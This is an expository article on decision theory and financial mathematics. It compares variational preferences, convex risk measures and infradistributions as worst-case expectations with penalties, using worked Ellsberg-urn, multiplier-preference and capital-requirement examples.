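# Variational preferences, convex risk measures and non-crisp infradistributions

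## Worst-case expected value and its dual description

Variational preferences, convex risk measures and infradistributions are mathematical frameworks for assigning one number to an uncertain payoff when the evaluator does not trust any single probability distribution. They come from economics, financial mathematics and AI alignment research, respectively. In outline, all three calculate the expected payoff under each of many distributions, add a constant that depends on the distribution, and take the smallest total.

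The setting needs little machinery. A *state* describes everything relevant that the valuer does not know, such as the colour of a ball or next year's interest rate. A *payoff function* f is a bounded function giving the utility or money f(s) received in each state s. Given a probability distribution p over finitely many states, the expected value of f is

Eₚ[f] = Σ p(s) f(s).

For a fixed p, the expectation Eₚ[f] is a *functional* of f, a rule that turns a whole function into one number. It is linear, meaning that Eₚ[af + bg] = a Eₚ[f] + b Eₚ[g], so two bets held together are worth the sum of their values, and doubling a bet doubles its value. It is also monotone (a payoff at least as high as another in every state has at least as high a value), and the value of a constant payoff is that constant. Conversely, any linear functional with these two properties is the expectation under exactly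 one p. So a functional that has these two properties but is not the expectation under a single probability cannot be linear.

### The Ellsberg urns

The standard case for giving it up comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 balls, red and black, in an unknown ratio. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they preferred to bet on the known urn. A small minority preferred the unknown urn, and some were indifferent throughout. The poll was informal, but Ellsberg also cited strong support from an almost identical experiment by John Chipman.

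No probability fits the majority's answers. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) sets out the arithmetic, where the value of a bet is the highest price worth paying for it. If red has probability q in an urn, a bet on red is worth 100q and a bet on black is worth 100(1 − q), so the two together are worth 100 whatever q is. The two bets on the unknown urn should therefore be worth as much in total as the two on the known urn, but the majority value both bets on the unknown urn below both bets on the known one.

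A *credal set* removes the contradiction. It is a closed convex set C of probability distributions, and the value of f is its smallest expectation over the set:

min over p in C of Eₚ[f].

For the unknown urn, let P(red) take any value from 1/2 − t to 1/2 + t. A bet on red has its lowest expected value, 100(1/2 − t), when P(red) = 1/2 − t. A bet on black has the same worst-case value, which occurs when P(red) = 1/2 + t. With t = 0.1, each bet is worth 40, compared with 50 for the known urn.

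We can require the set to be closed and convex without changing the worst-case expected value. The expectation under a mixture of two distributions lies between the expectations under each, so adding mixtures to the set never lowers the worst case. Adding limits doesn't lower it either.

Worst-case expected value is not linear here because the worst distribution for red differs from the worst one for black. Someone who holds both bets on the unknown urn is certain to receive $100 and should value the pair at $100, although each bet alone is worth $40. Similarly, someone who tosses a fair coin to pick the colour has a one-half chance of winning whatever the ratio in the urn. Ellsberg saw this loophole and never let subjects choose both a colour and an urn. Kosoy notes more generally that under a credal set a randomised decision can be strictly better than every deterministic one, which cannot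 happen under a single prior.

Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People very often prefer $100 on red to $100 on black, but prefer $100 on "black or yellow" to $100 on "red or yellow". Within each pair, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow. By the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which Leonard Savage had derived expected utility, that common payoff should make no difference, so someone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". If P(black) can range from 0 to 2/3, the worst-case expected values are about $33 for red, $0 for black, $67 for "black or yellow" and $33 for "red or yellow", which matches the observed preferences.

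Ellsberg imagined a defender of Savage objecting that the rule is unreasonable because it counts the bad possibilities twice, since a best estimate of the probabilities already gives them their proper weight. The imagined reply is that someone who knows how little evidence supports the estimate may sensibly ask how badly things could go if it is wrong. Ellsberg did not find this reasoning compelling, but he thought the case against it was no more so.

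### Maxmin expected utility

The statistician Abraham Wald had recommended minimax decisions in 1950 for experimenters without a known prior, and Cedric Smith had proposed intervals of priors in 1961. But economists lacked an account of which preferences a worst case over probabilities describes. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) supplied one in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, and the version they published in 1989 is the usual reference.

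They consider *acts*, which assign to each state a lottery with known odds, so that two acts can be mixed state by state. A person's ranking of acts then takes the form

f is at least as good as g exactly when min over p in C of Eₚ[u(f)] ≥ min over p in C of Eₚ[u(g)],

for some utility function u and some closed convex set C, if and only if it satisfies five axioms. Three are familiar: the ranking is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and it respects dominance. The other two carry the theory.

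- *Certainty independence*: a preference for f over g survives when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same constant act.
- *Uncertainty aversion*: if f and g are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Classical expected utility has a stronger independence axiom, which applies to mixtures with any act, not only constant ones. This axiom rules out a preference for hedges such as the pair of bets on the unknown urn. The preferences determine C uniquely unless the person is indifferent between all acts.

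A distribution in the credal set counts fully and one outside it is ignored, so the set cannot represent degrees of plausibility. Someone may find an even split in the unknown urn quite plausible, a 60–40 split somewhat less plausible, and a 90–10 split barely conceivable, but they must still choose a cutoff and treat every distribution inside it alike.

Under worst-case expected value, caution scales in exact proportion to the stake. If not knowing the urn's contents lowers the value of a $100 bet by $10, it lowers the value of a $1 bet by ten cents and that of a $100 million bet by $10 million. Ellsberg's imaginary chooser did not feel this way. The chooser said of the best estimate, "I'd back it if we were betting with pennies", but would also consider the worst case when the stakes were important.

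Ellsberg's formal rule does not capture this either. It scores an act by ρ times its expectation under the best estimate plus 1 − ρ times its worst expectation, where ρ measures confidence in the estimate. This score is the worst-case expectation over a smaller credal set, obtained by moving every member of the original set a fraction ρ of the way towards the best estimate. In the three-colour urn, with ρ = 1/4 and a best estimate of one third for each colour, the range of P(black) shrinks from [0, 2/3] to [1/12, 7/12]. Each distribution is still either in the set or outside it, so the rule does not grade distributions, and the score still doubles when the payoffs double.

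The remedy is to attach a number, called a *penalty*, to each distribution. Föllmer, Schied and Weber (2007), in *Robust preferences and robust portfolio choice*, describe this as taking different models "more or less seriously". Maxmin expected utility is the special case in which every penalty is zero or infinite.

### Slopes and intercepts

A graph shows where such numbers come from. Take two states, red and black. A payoff function is now a pair (x, y), a point on the floor, and its value h(x, y) is a height above (or below) that point. An ordinary expectation qx + (1 − q)y is a tilted plane through the origin. Take several planes and keep the lowest at each point, and the surface that results is *concave*: the straight segment joining any two of its points never rises above it. Under maxmin expected utility every plane passes through the origin. Now let some of them sit higher. Suppose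 h(x, y) is the smallest of

- x/2 + y/2,
- x/4 + 3y/4 + 10,
- 3x/4 + y/4 + 10.

Setting y = 0 gives a slice through the surface that shows the value of a bet paying x on red and nothing on black. If x is negative, the bet loses |x| on red.

| x | x/2 | x/4 + 10 | 3x/4 + 10 | h(x, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −50 | −15 | −65 | −65 |
| −40 | −20 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| 20 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
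| 100 | 50 | 35 | 85 | 35 |

As a function of x, the value has slope 1/2 between −40 and 40, slope 1/4 above 40 and slope 3/4 below −40. A bet of 20 is worth 10, but a bet of 100 is worth only 35. No credal set produces these values, because multiplying the stake by five would have to multiply the value by five. Here small bets are valued at even odds and only large ones are valued cautiously, which is much closer to the remark about pennies.

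Conversely, we can start with a concave surface, the graph of h, and take the planes that touch it from above. Each plane has one slope for each state, and these slopes are the weights of a *measure*. If h is monotone, none of the weights is negative. Each plane also has a constant, its height at the origin. The surface is the lower envelope of these planes, so the pairs of measures and constants describe it completely. These pairs are the *dual description* of h. Economists call the constants penalties, and infra-Bayesians call the pairs a-measures.

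To find the constant that belongs to a measure m, write m(f) for Σ m(s) f(s). The plane m(f) + b stays on or above h exactly when b ≥ h(f) − m(f) for every f, so the lowest such plane has

b(m) = sup over f of (h(f) − m(f)).

The *concave conjugate* of h is this quantity with its sign reversed:

h⋆(m) = inf over f of (m(f) − h(f)) = −b(m).

In the example, a distribution with P(red) = q receives the constant 40·|q − 1/2| for q between 1/4 and 3/4. This formula matches the constants 0 and 10 of the three original planes and also gives constants for the distributions between them. At q = 3/8 the constant is 5, and the plane touches the surface along the crease where two of the original planes meet. For q below 1/4 or above 3/4 the constant is infinite, because a plane with such a slope cuts through the surface somewhere, however large a finite constant is added to it.

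By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, if h is concave, upper semicontinuous (its value at a point is never below the limit of its values at points approaching it) and finite, then h(f) = inf over m of (m(f) − h⋆(m)) for every f. With finitely many states, the continuity condition holds automatically, because a finite concave function on a finite-dimensional space is continuous. Föllmer and colleagues explain that with infinitely many states, getting ordinary probability measures requires an extra continuity assumption. Without it, the measures may be only finitely additive, meaning that probabilities need add up only over finitely many separate events.

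Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem can be described the same way. For each payoff function with positive value, their proof uses a separating plane to find a probability whose expectation equals the worst-case value at that function and is at least the worst-case value at every other function. The set C is the closed convex hull of these probabilities. The intercepts are zero because doubling f always doubles h(f), and so also doubles h(f) − m(f). The supremum of this difference over all f is therefore unchanged by doubling, so it must be zero or infinite.

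### Signs and origins

From here on a value is a number to be maximised, h is concave, and the penalty is added before the minimum. Economists write the penalty as c, financial mathematicians often as α, and infra-Bayesians write the constant in an a-measure as b. Risk measures run the other way, since a high number is bad news. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, assign to a position X, on a finite set of scenarios, the risk

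ρ(X) = sup over p of (Eₚ[−X] − α(p)).

Setting h = −ρ turns this into h(X) = inf over p of (Eₚ[X] + α(p)). Because ρ is convex, h is concave.

The financial framework is the oldest of the three. In 1999 Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed *coherent* risk measures, which are worst cases over a plain set of probabilities. Föllmer and Schied wanted a capital requirement, the smallest amount of safe money that makes a position acceptable. They objected that a position's risk need not grow in proportion to its size, because a very large position may be hard to sell. David Heath independently stated the finite version of their theorem. The economists' framework came next. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterised a class of preferences that includes both Gilboa and Schmeidler's and the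 "multiplier preferences" of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent. Macroeconomists already used multiplier preferences widely, and the theorem gave them a foundation in choice behaviour. Infradistributions date from 2020, when Alexander Appel, writing as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy began a series of posts with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They were working on a problem in learning theory. A Bayesian learner's usual guarantees assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, which is hard to defend for an agent smaller than the world it lives in. Appel and Kosoy now send newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, because the notation of the original posts is obsolete.

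## Variational preferences: worst-case choice with a penalty on each probability

Economists in Savage's tradition start from a person's ranking of acts, which choices can in principle reveal, rather than from what the person says they believe. They then look for a formula that produces the same ranking, and its probabilities and utilities describe the person's choices. Maccheroni and colleagues worked this way, so an observer has to infer the penalty c in their formula from what a person chooses. Economists disagree about whether c measures a belief or a taste.

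### Acts and axioms

The setting is Gilboa and Schmeidler's, which economists usually name after Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann. An act assigns a lottery to each state, which separates the known chances within a lottery from uncertainty about the state. A bet on red from Ellsberg's known urn is the same lottery in every state, so it is a *constant act*. The same bet on the unknown urn pays $100 in some states and nothing in others. In each state, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives f's lottery with chance α and g's lottery with chance 1 − α. If u is the expected utility of a lottery, then u(f) is a payoff function that gives the utility of act f in each state.

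The 2006 axioms keep four of Gilboa and Schmeidler's five and weaken the other, certainty independence. *The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) states both versions in a form that makes the difference easy to see. Here x and y are constant acts, and the weights α and β lie strictly between 0 and 1.

- *Certainty independence*: if αf + (1 − α)x is at least as good as αg + (1 − α)x, then βf + (1 − β)y is at least as good as βg + (1 − β)y.
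- *Weak certainty independence*: the same, but only for β = α.

Weak certainty independence therefore lets the constant change while the weight stays fixed. Under the three-plane valuation h from the red-and-black example, a bet that pays 100 on red and nothing on black has value 35, so a sure 40 is better. Now mix both options with a sure 0, keeping a weight of 1/5 on each. The bet shrinks to 20 on red, which has value 10, and the sure amount shrinks to 8, so the bet is now better. Certainty independence rules out this reversal, but weak certainty independence allows it because the stakes have changed. If a sure 50 then replaces the sure 0 in both mixtures, the options are worth 50 and 48, and the bet remains better, as the weak axiom requires. Under that axiom, someone may refuse a large gamble and accept a smaller copy of it, but adding the same sure amount to both options cannot reverse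 their preference.

### From the axioms to the formula

*Simple Proofs of the Variational and Multiple Priors Representations* (Ball, 2023) derives the formula with little more than the Hahn–Banach theorem, which supplies a plane touching a concave surface at a given point. The original proof used the theory of niveloids, a class of functionals for which adding a constant to the input adds the same constant to the output.

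Ball begins with constant acts, where weak certainty independence already gives ordinary expected utility. Suppose someone is indifferent between lotteries x and y, but prefers an even mixture of x and z to an even mixture of y and z. By weak certainty independence, this preference still holds when another lottery replaces z. Replacing z with x shows that x is better than an even mixture of x and y, and replacing z with y shows that this mixture is better than y. So x is better than y, which contradicts the indifference.

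Continuity then implies that every act f has a *certainty equivalent*, a constant act x_f that is exactly as good as f. The value of f is u(x_f), and h is the rule that takes the payoff function u(f) to this value.

The next step is the one that matters most for comparing the three frameworks. Take a payoff function φ and a weight α. By definition, αφ is exactly as good as the constant h(αφ). Both can be read as mixtures that put weight 1 − α on a sure 0. Weak certainty independence lets a sure k replace the 0 on both sides, so

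h(αφ + (1 − α)k) = h(αφ) + (1 − α)k.

Adding a constant to the payoff therefore adds the same constant to the value (constant additivity), as long as the utilities stay within the available range.

Adding a constant to a payoff raises h by the same constant, which also helps to prove that h is concave. The uncertainty aversion axiom covers only equally good acts. If ψ is worth more than φ, we can add the difference to φ, apply the axiom to the two payoffs now that they are equally good, and then subtract the amount this added to the mixture.

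A monotone, concave h has touching planes m(φ) + b, where m is a measure. If we start at the point of contact and add k to the payoff in every state, constant additivity means h rises by k, while the plane rises by k times the total weight of m. The plane must stay on or above h whether k is positive or negative, so the total weight of m must be 1. Every measure in the dual description is therefore a probability.

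The theorem of Maccheroni and colleagues states that a ranking satisfies the axioms exactly when it orders acts by

V(f) = min over p of (Eₚ[u(f)] + c(p))

for some non-constant utility u and some *ambiguity index* c, which gives each probability a penalty between 0 and ∞. The index meets three conditions. Its minimum is zero, since otherwise a sure utility of 10 would have a value other than 10. It is convex, so a mixture of two probabilities never has a penalty above the corresponding average of their penalties. And it is lower semicontinuous, meaning that it never jumps upwards at a limit point, which guarantees that some probability achieves the minimum. Convexity and lower semicontinuity place no restriction on behaviour, just as a credal set can be closed and convex without loss. As before, infinitely many states call for one more continuity axiom if the probabilities are to be countably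 additive.

### Recovering the penalty from choices

The utility u is unique up to its zero and its unit, and changing the unit rescales c by the same factor. For a given u, one index is always available:

c*(p) = sup over f of (u(x_f) − Eₚ[u(f)]).

To find the penalty on p, an observer would ask for the certainty equivalent of each act, subtract the act's expected utility under p from the utility of that equivalent, and take the largest difference. This is the intercept formula for touching planes, written in terms of choices. If the certainty equivalent of an act has utility 35 and the act's expected utility under p is 20, the penalty on p must be at least 15, because a smaller penalty would make the minimum less than 35.

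If utility is unbounded above or below, c* is the only index that fits. If it is bounded, there may be many, and Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues proved that they run from c*, the smallest, to a largest index d*. These two can differ greatly, as they do for someone who maximises expected utility with P(red) = 1/2 when all utilities lie between 0 and 1. The formula gives c* = |q − 1/2| for the distribution with P(red) = q, while d* is 0 at q = 1/2 and infinite everywhere else. Both produce the same choices because, with utilities in this range, moving q away from 1/2 never lowers expected utility by more than the penalty it adds. A finite penalty on a probability therefore doesn't show that the person considers that probability.

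### Smaller penalties, more aversion

One person is more ambiguity averse than another if, whenever the first accepts an uncertain act f over a constant act x, the second does too. For two people with the same unbounded utility, the first is more averse exactly when their penalties satisfy c₁(p) ≤ c₂(p) for every p. The "if" direction is immediate, because lowering the penalties cannot raise the value of an uncertain act and doesn't change the value of a constant act.

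If c is zero everywhere, V(f) is the utility in the worst state. If c is zero at one probability and infinite elsewhere, V(f) is the expected utility under that probability. Every other index has c(q) = 0 for some q, and V(f) then lies between the utility in the worst state and the expected utility under q.

Constant additivity requires a person to remain as wary of ambiguity as before when their utility rises by the same amount in every state. In *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*, Xue (2012) axiomatised a larger class of preferences, in which people may take on more uncertainty as they grow wealthier. Variational preferences are the members of that class whose aversion stays constant.

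### Multiplier preferences

Maxmin expected utility has penalties of 0 inside a credal set and ∞ outside it. The best-known index with values in between comes from Hansen and Sargent, who wanted decision rules for macroeconomic models that would still work tolerably if the model was somewhat wrong. Their decision-maker has a best guess q, called the *reference probability*, and the penalty is

c(p) = θ R(p‖q), where R(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)).

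R is *relative entropy*, a measure of how far p is from q. It is zero when p = q and infinite when p gives positive probability to a state that has probability zero under q. A larger value of the parameter θ > 0 represents more trust in q, and at θ = ∞ the criterion is expected utility under q.

The minimum has a closed form:

min over p of (Eₚ[φ] + θ R(p‖q)) = −θ ln E_q[exp(−φ/θ)].

The minimizing probability is proportional to q(s) exp(−φ(s)/θ). Compared with q, it gives more weight to bad states and less to good ones, and the difference is larger when θ is smaller.

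Suppose a bet yields utility 1 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, the best guess is that the coin is fair, and θ = 1. The bet's value is −ln((1 + e⁻¹)/2) ≈ 0.380. The minimising probability of heads is about 0.269, so the expected utility is also about 0.269, and adding the penalty of about 0.111 gives 0.380. Other prizes give the following.

| Utility if heads | Expected utility at even odds | Minimising P(heads) | Penalty | Value |
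|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.001 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.00005 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Doubt about the coin hardly affects the value when the prize is smallest, but almost entirely determines it when the prize is largest. No prize can raise the value above ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the penalty on the belief that heads never comes up.

Hansen and Sargent also proposed *constraint preferences*, which take the worst expected utility over all p with R(p‖q) below a fixed limit. Those are maxmin preferences with an entropy ball as the credal set. Applied work mostly uses the multiplier version because it is easier to solve.

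### Strzalecki's axiom

The 2006 axioms allow almost any penalty, so they give no reason to choose relative entropy in particular. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, showed that the missing axiom is Savage's sure-thing principle, applied to Anscombe–Aumann acts. If at least three disjoint events matter to the person's choices, a variational preference that satisfies the continuity axiom for countable additivity is a multiplier preference exactly when it obeys the sure-thing principle.

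The proof shows how the sure-thing principle leads to the entropy penalty. Together with the other axioms, the principle yields a ranking by E_q[v(u(f))] for some increasing function v, which economists call *second-order expected utility*. By constant additivity, adding any constant k to all utilities must leave this ranking unchanged, so v(x + k) must equal a(k)v(x) + b(k) for some numbers a(k) > 0 and b(k). Up to scale and origin, the only increasing concave solutions are the straight line, which gives expected utility, and −exp(−x/θ), which gives the multiplier formula. Relative entropy is therefore the only measure of distance from q that gives variational preferences a second-order expected utility form.

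A preference with a relative-entropy penalty obeys the sure-thing principle and can still fit Ellsberg's two-urn example, because the person applies u alone to the known urn and −exp(−u/θ) to the unknown one. With utilities 0 and 1 and θ = 1, a bet on the known urn is worth 0.5 and a bet on the unknown urn 0.380. Relative entropy is a convenient penalty, but it cannot fit the three-colour urn if the three colours are the states, because the usual choices there violate the sure-thing principle itself.

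Strzalecki also showed how to measure θ. If u belongs to a one-parameter family of utility functions, the sure sum that a person considers as good as a bet on the known urn determines the curvature of u. How much lower the sure sum is for the same bet on the unknown urn then determines θ. Macroeconomists had set θ by a rule of thumb, based on how hard it would be to tell the competing models apart statistically. An experimental estimate would give them a value to compare with theirs.

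### Mean-variance preferences

A working-paper version of the theorem, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2004), in *Variational representation of preferences under ambiguity*, had already listed another special case, the mean-variance preferences that Harry Markowitz and James Tobin made standard in finance. Replace relative entropy with the *Gini index*,

χ²(p‖q) = ½ Σ q(s) (p(s)/q(s) − 1)²,

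and multiply it by λ > 0. As Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, record, the value is then

E_q[u(f)] − Var_q(u(f))/(2λ),

provided that this expression is monotone at f. For the coin bet with λ = 1 it gives 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, close to the entropic 0.380.

The proviso matters because plain mean-variance scoring can rank a worse bet above a better one. A prize of 2 scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a prize of 4 scores 2 − 2 = 0, even though the second bet never pays less than the first and sometimes pays more. The variational formula avoids this. The minimising probability of heads reaches zero at a prize of 2, so the value stays at 0.5 for all larger prizes.

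### Penalties as distance from a set of models

A single reference probability is often too much to ask. A government choosing a climate policy has several climate models, cannot say which is best, and suspects that all of them are wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues treat these as separate worries. They start with a set Q of *structured models*, which have some scientific motivation, and admit every other probability as an *unstructured* model whose only job is to represent possible errors. The criterion is

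V(f) = min over p of (Eₚ[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q)),

where c(p, q) is a statistical distance, zero only when p = q. The penalty on p is its distance from the nearest structured model.

With c = λR, the new criterion gives the lowest multiplier value over Q. Let Q contain every coin whose chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and let λ = 1. Maxmin over Q values the bet with utility 1 on heads and 0 on tails at 0.4. The new criterion values it at about 0.291, and the minimum occurs at a chance of heads of about 0.197, well outside Q.

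The axioms concern two rankings of acts. The *mental* ranking puts f above g only if f does at least as well by the penalised criterion for every q in Q, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The *behavioural* ranking must rank every pair. It agrees with the mental ranking on the pairs that one ranks, and otherwise puts a sure option above an uncertain one. This preference for sure options leads to the minimum over Q.

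This theory needs the weak form of certainty independence. If either ranking satisfied the full axiom, the behavioural ranking would be maxmin over Q, and any p outside the convex hull of Q would have an infinite penalty. The decision-maker would then act as if misspecification were no concern. The full axiom rules out a finite penalty that matters at some stakes and not at others.

### Belief or taste

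In Maccheroni and colleagues' formula, u represents attitudes to risk and c represents attitudes to ambiguity, which makes c a taste. Yet the usual explanation of multiplier preferences is about belief. Strzalecki describes someone who finds many probabilities plausible, but less plausible the farther they are from q.

The multiplier-preference formula −θ ln E_q[exp(−u/θ)] fits both a person who distrusts q and a person who trusts q completely but dislikes variation across states more than variation within a lottery. Both would make the same choice between any two acts, so their choices cannot show which explanation is right.

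The single-belief reading fits only some variational preferences. A person is *probabilistically sophisticated* if, for some single probability over states, their ranking of acts depends only on the odds each act gives to each outcome. Strzalecki (2011), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Variational Preferences*, proved that a probabilistically sophisticated variational preference must be expected utility if bets on even one event satisfy the independence axiom. So if someone with variational preferences follows expected utility when betting on a trusted coin but departs from it elsewhere, no single probability can account for their choices.

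Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues try to infer both belief and taste from a person's choices. They call f *unambiguously* better than g if f remains at least as good after both are mixed, in any proportion, with any third act. The person seems sure of these comparisons, which hold exactly when f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every probability in a set C*. They interpret C* as the uncertainty the person perceives. It is the closure of the set where d* is finite, while c* captures the person's attitude to that uncertainty. This division works well for maxmin preferences, where C* is the credal set, but less well for multiplier preferences. With finitely many states, unbounded utility and a q that gives every state positive probability, C* contains every probability whenever θ is finite. Someone with θ = 1,000, who is nearly an expected-utility maximiser, would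 then perceive as much uncertainty as someone with θ = 0.1.

In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Klaus Nehring argues that Ellsberg's choices deserve attention because of what they suggest about people's knowledge, and that otherwise they would be "just another behavioral anomaly". On this view, theories that only weaken the sure-thing principle to fit those choices are handicapped from the start.

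The misspecification criterion partly accommodates this objection, since it takes Q as given information instead of trying to infer it from choices. This makes it possible to distinguish two people whose choices are the same because both use maxmin over the same Q. One knows that the true model is in Q, and so differs from a misspecification-averse person in information. The other suspects that it is not but does not mind, and so differs in taste.

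## Convex risk measures: how much capital makes a position acceptable

A bank holds a position with an uncertain outcome, and a supervisor wants the bank to be able to survive it. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) surveys the theory that grew out of asking how much cash the bank must add before the supervisor will accept the position. A position is a payoff function X, which gives the bank's profit or loss in each scenario at the end of a trading period, discounted at the risk-free interest rate. Its risk ρ(X) is the cash required, and h(X) = −ρ(X) is again its value.

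### Acceptance sets

Economists infer their formula from a person's choices, but the supervisor starts with a rule. The rule is an *acceptance set* A, which contains the positions that need no further capital. Any position that pays at least as much as an acceptable one in every scenario must also be acceptable, and a constant position is acceptable exactly when the constant reaches some finite threshold. The capital requirement is then

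ρ(X) = inf{m : X + m is in A},

the smallest amount of cash that brings X into the set.

The supervisor looks only at the total, so if X needs m in cash, then X with a sure k added needs m − k. Hence ρ(X + k) = ρ(X) − k, which is cash additivity for ρ and constant additivity for h. Neither condition on A is needed for this. Frittelli (2010), in *Lectures for the Course on Foundations of Mathematical Finance*, notes that, conversely, every cash-additive ρ comes from some set A. The positions with ρ(X) ≤ 0 form such a set, because X + m belongs to it exactly when m ≥ ρ(X).

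For variational preferences, constant additivity came from weak certainty independence, an axiom that a person's choices can violate. Here it holds because ρ measures the cash needed to make a position acceptable, even if the supervisor's own attitudes are not constant additive. Suppose the supervisor accepts a position X when E_P[ℓ(−X)] is at most some threshold, where P is a probability and ℓ is an increasing convex function that gives large losses extra weight. Föllmer and Weber point out that this weighted loss is not cash additive. An extra 5 in cash may lower it a lot for a bank close to ruin and hardly at all for a safe one. But the cash needed to bring it down to the threshold is cash additive, because an extra 5 in cash always reduces the amount needed by 5.

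The derivation assumes that a unit of cash added today is worth exactly one discounted unit in every scenario. A risk-free asset guarantees this, but the assumption may fail when the interest rate is uncertain, and some later measures are only cash-subadditive. Hamel (2018), in *Monetary Measures of Risk*, credits economist Menahem Yaari with an early and clear account of the assumed property as "linearity in payments".

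Other properties of A carry over to ρ. If A is convex, so is ρ. When X + m and Y + n are both acceptable, an even mixture of them is too, so half of X plus half of Y needs at most the average of m and n in capital. If A is a cone, meaning that every positive multiple of an acceptable position is acceptable, then ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for λ ≥ 0.

*Value at Risk*, which Föllmer and Weber call the industry standard, has an acceptance set that is not convex. A position is acceptable at level λ if its probability of a loss is at most λ. For example, a position that loses 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise breaks even needs no capital at the 10% level. A combination of half of this position and half of an independent one with the same odds loses something with probability 0.19, so it needs capital of 5. Diversification has therefore raised the capital requirement. Value at Risk also doesn't account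 for the size of unlikely losses, so the original position would need no capital even if it could lose 10 million.

### Coherent measures and large positions

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a better measure should have: monotonicity, cash additivity, *subadditivity* (ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)) and *positive homogeneity* (ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for λ ≥ 0). The acceptance set of a coherent measure is a convex cone, so an acceptable position remains acceptable at any size.

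Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues (2021), in *Star-shaped Risk Measures*, recount the original argument for positive homogeneity. Like Föllmer and Schied's objection to the axiom, it starts from the difficulty of selling a very large position, which suggests that doubling a position should at least double its risk, so ρ(2X) ≥ 2ρ(X). Subadditivity, applied to two copies of X, gives ρ(2X) ≤ 2ρ(X), so the two sides must be equal. Doubling a position then exactly doubles its risk, which leaves out the extra risk of large positions that motivated the argument.

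Föllmer and Schied kept the concern about large positions and gave up subadditivity and positive homogeneity. In their place they required only convexity,

ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for λ between 0 and 1.

Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002), in *Putting order in risk measures*, independently introduced axioms for convex risk measures and used duality to link them with pricing rules. Convexity still rewards diversification, but it allows risk to grow faster than the size of the position. Since X is an equal mixture of 2X and 0, convexity gives ρ(X) ≤ ½ρ(2X) when ρ(0) = 0. Doubling a position then at least doubles the capital it requires.

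Limits on trading can produce such growth even when the supervisor's rule is coherent. Suppose the supervisor accepts only positions that cannot lose money, and the bank may buy up to ten insurance contracts, each of which costs 0.1 and pays 1 if the loss occurs. A possible loss of 10 then needs capital of 1, the price of ten contracts. A possible loss of 20 needs 11, because the bank must also hold 10 against the half it cannot insure. Without the limit, a possible loss of 20 would need 2.

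Some critics also reject subadditivity for ordinary mergers. Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, argues that merging two banks can create extra risk. A convex measure allows this, since ρ(X + Y) may exceed ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Castagnoli and colleagues think that convexity is too strong a requirement in some markets. A derivatives dealer may have to clear a trade through one of several clearing houses, which collect a safety deposit, or margin, from each participant. If every clearing house sets its margin by a convex measure and the dealer picks the cheapest, the dealer's margin is the minimum of several convex functions, which need not be convex. Castagnoli and colleagues therefore replace convexity with the weaker condition that ρ(λX) ≥ λρ(X) for λ > 1. They prove that every risk measure with this property, including Value at Risk, is a minimum of convex risk measures.

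### The penalty as a tolerated loss

A convex risk measure has the dual description given earlier,

ρ(X) = sup over Q of (E_Q[−X] − α(Q)),

where the *minimal penalty* comes straight from the acceptance set:

α(Q) = sup over X in A of E_Q[−X].

The penalty α(Q) is the largest expected loss under Q among acceptable positions. Föllmer and Weber liken each probability Q to a stress test. A position passes if its expected loss under every Q is at most α(Q), so α(Q) is the largest expected loss that the supervisor tolerates in test Q.

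The first half of Föllmer and Schied's proof for finitely many scenarios shows that ρ(X) ≥ E_Q[−X] − α(Q) for every Q. The position X + ρ(X) is acceptable, so its expected loss under Q, which is E_Q[−X] − ρ(X), is at most α(Q). Rearranging gives the bound.

For the other half of the proof, let m be any number below ρ(X), so that X + m lies outside A. Because A is closed and convex, a plane separates X + m from it. A contains everything that pays more than an acceptable position, so the plane's coefficients cannot have opposite signs, and after rescaling they form a probability Q. Under Q, the expected loss of X + m is greater than that of any acceptable position, so E_Q[−X] − m > α(Q), or m < E_Q[−X] − α(Q). Since m can be arbitrarily close to ρ(X), the supremum is at least ρ(X).

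We can compute the penalty by hand when at most ten insurance contracts are available. If the loss has probability q under Q, each contract has an expected profit of q − 0.1. A position is acceptable if some number of contracts, up to ten, removes every possible loss, so its expected loss is at most the expected profit on those contracts. The penalty is therefore 10(q − 0.1) when q is above 0.1 and zero otherwise. For a possible loss of 10, the penalised expected loss is 10q − 10(q − 0.1) = 1 for every q ≥ 0.1. For a possible loss of 20, it is 10q + 1 over the same range, which is largest at q = 1 and gives the 11 found above.

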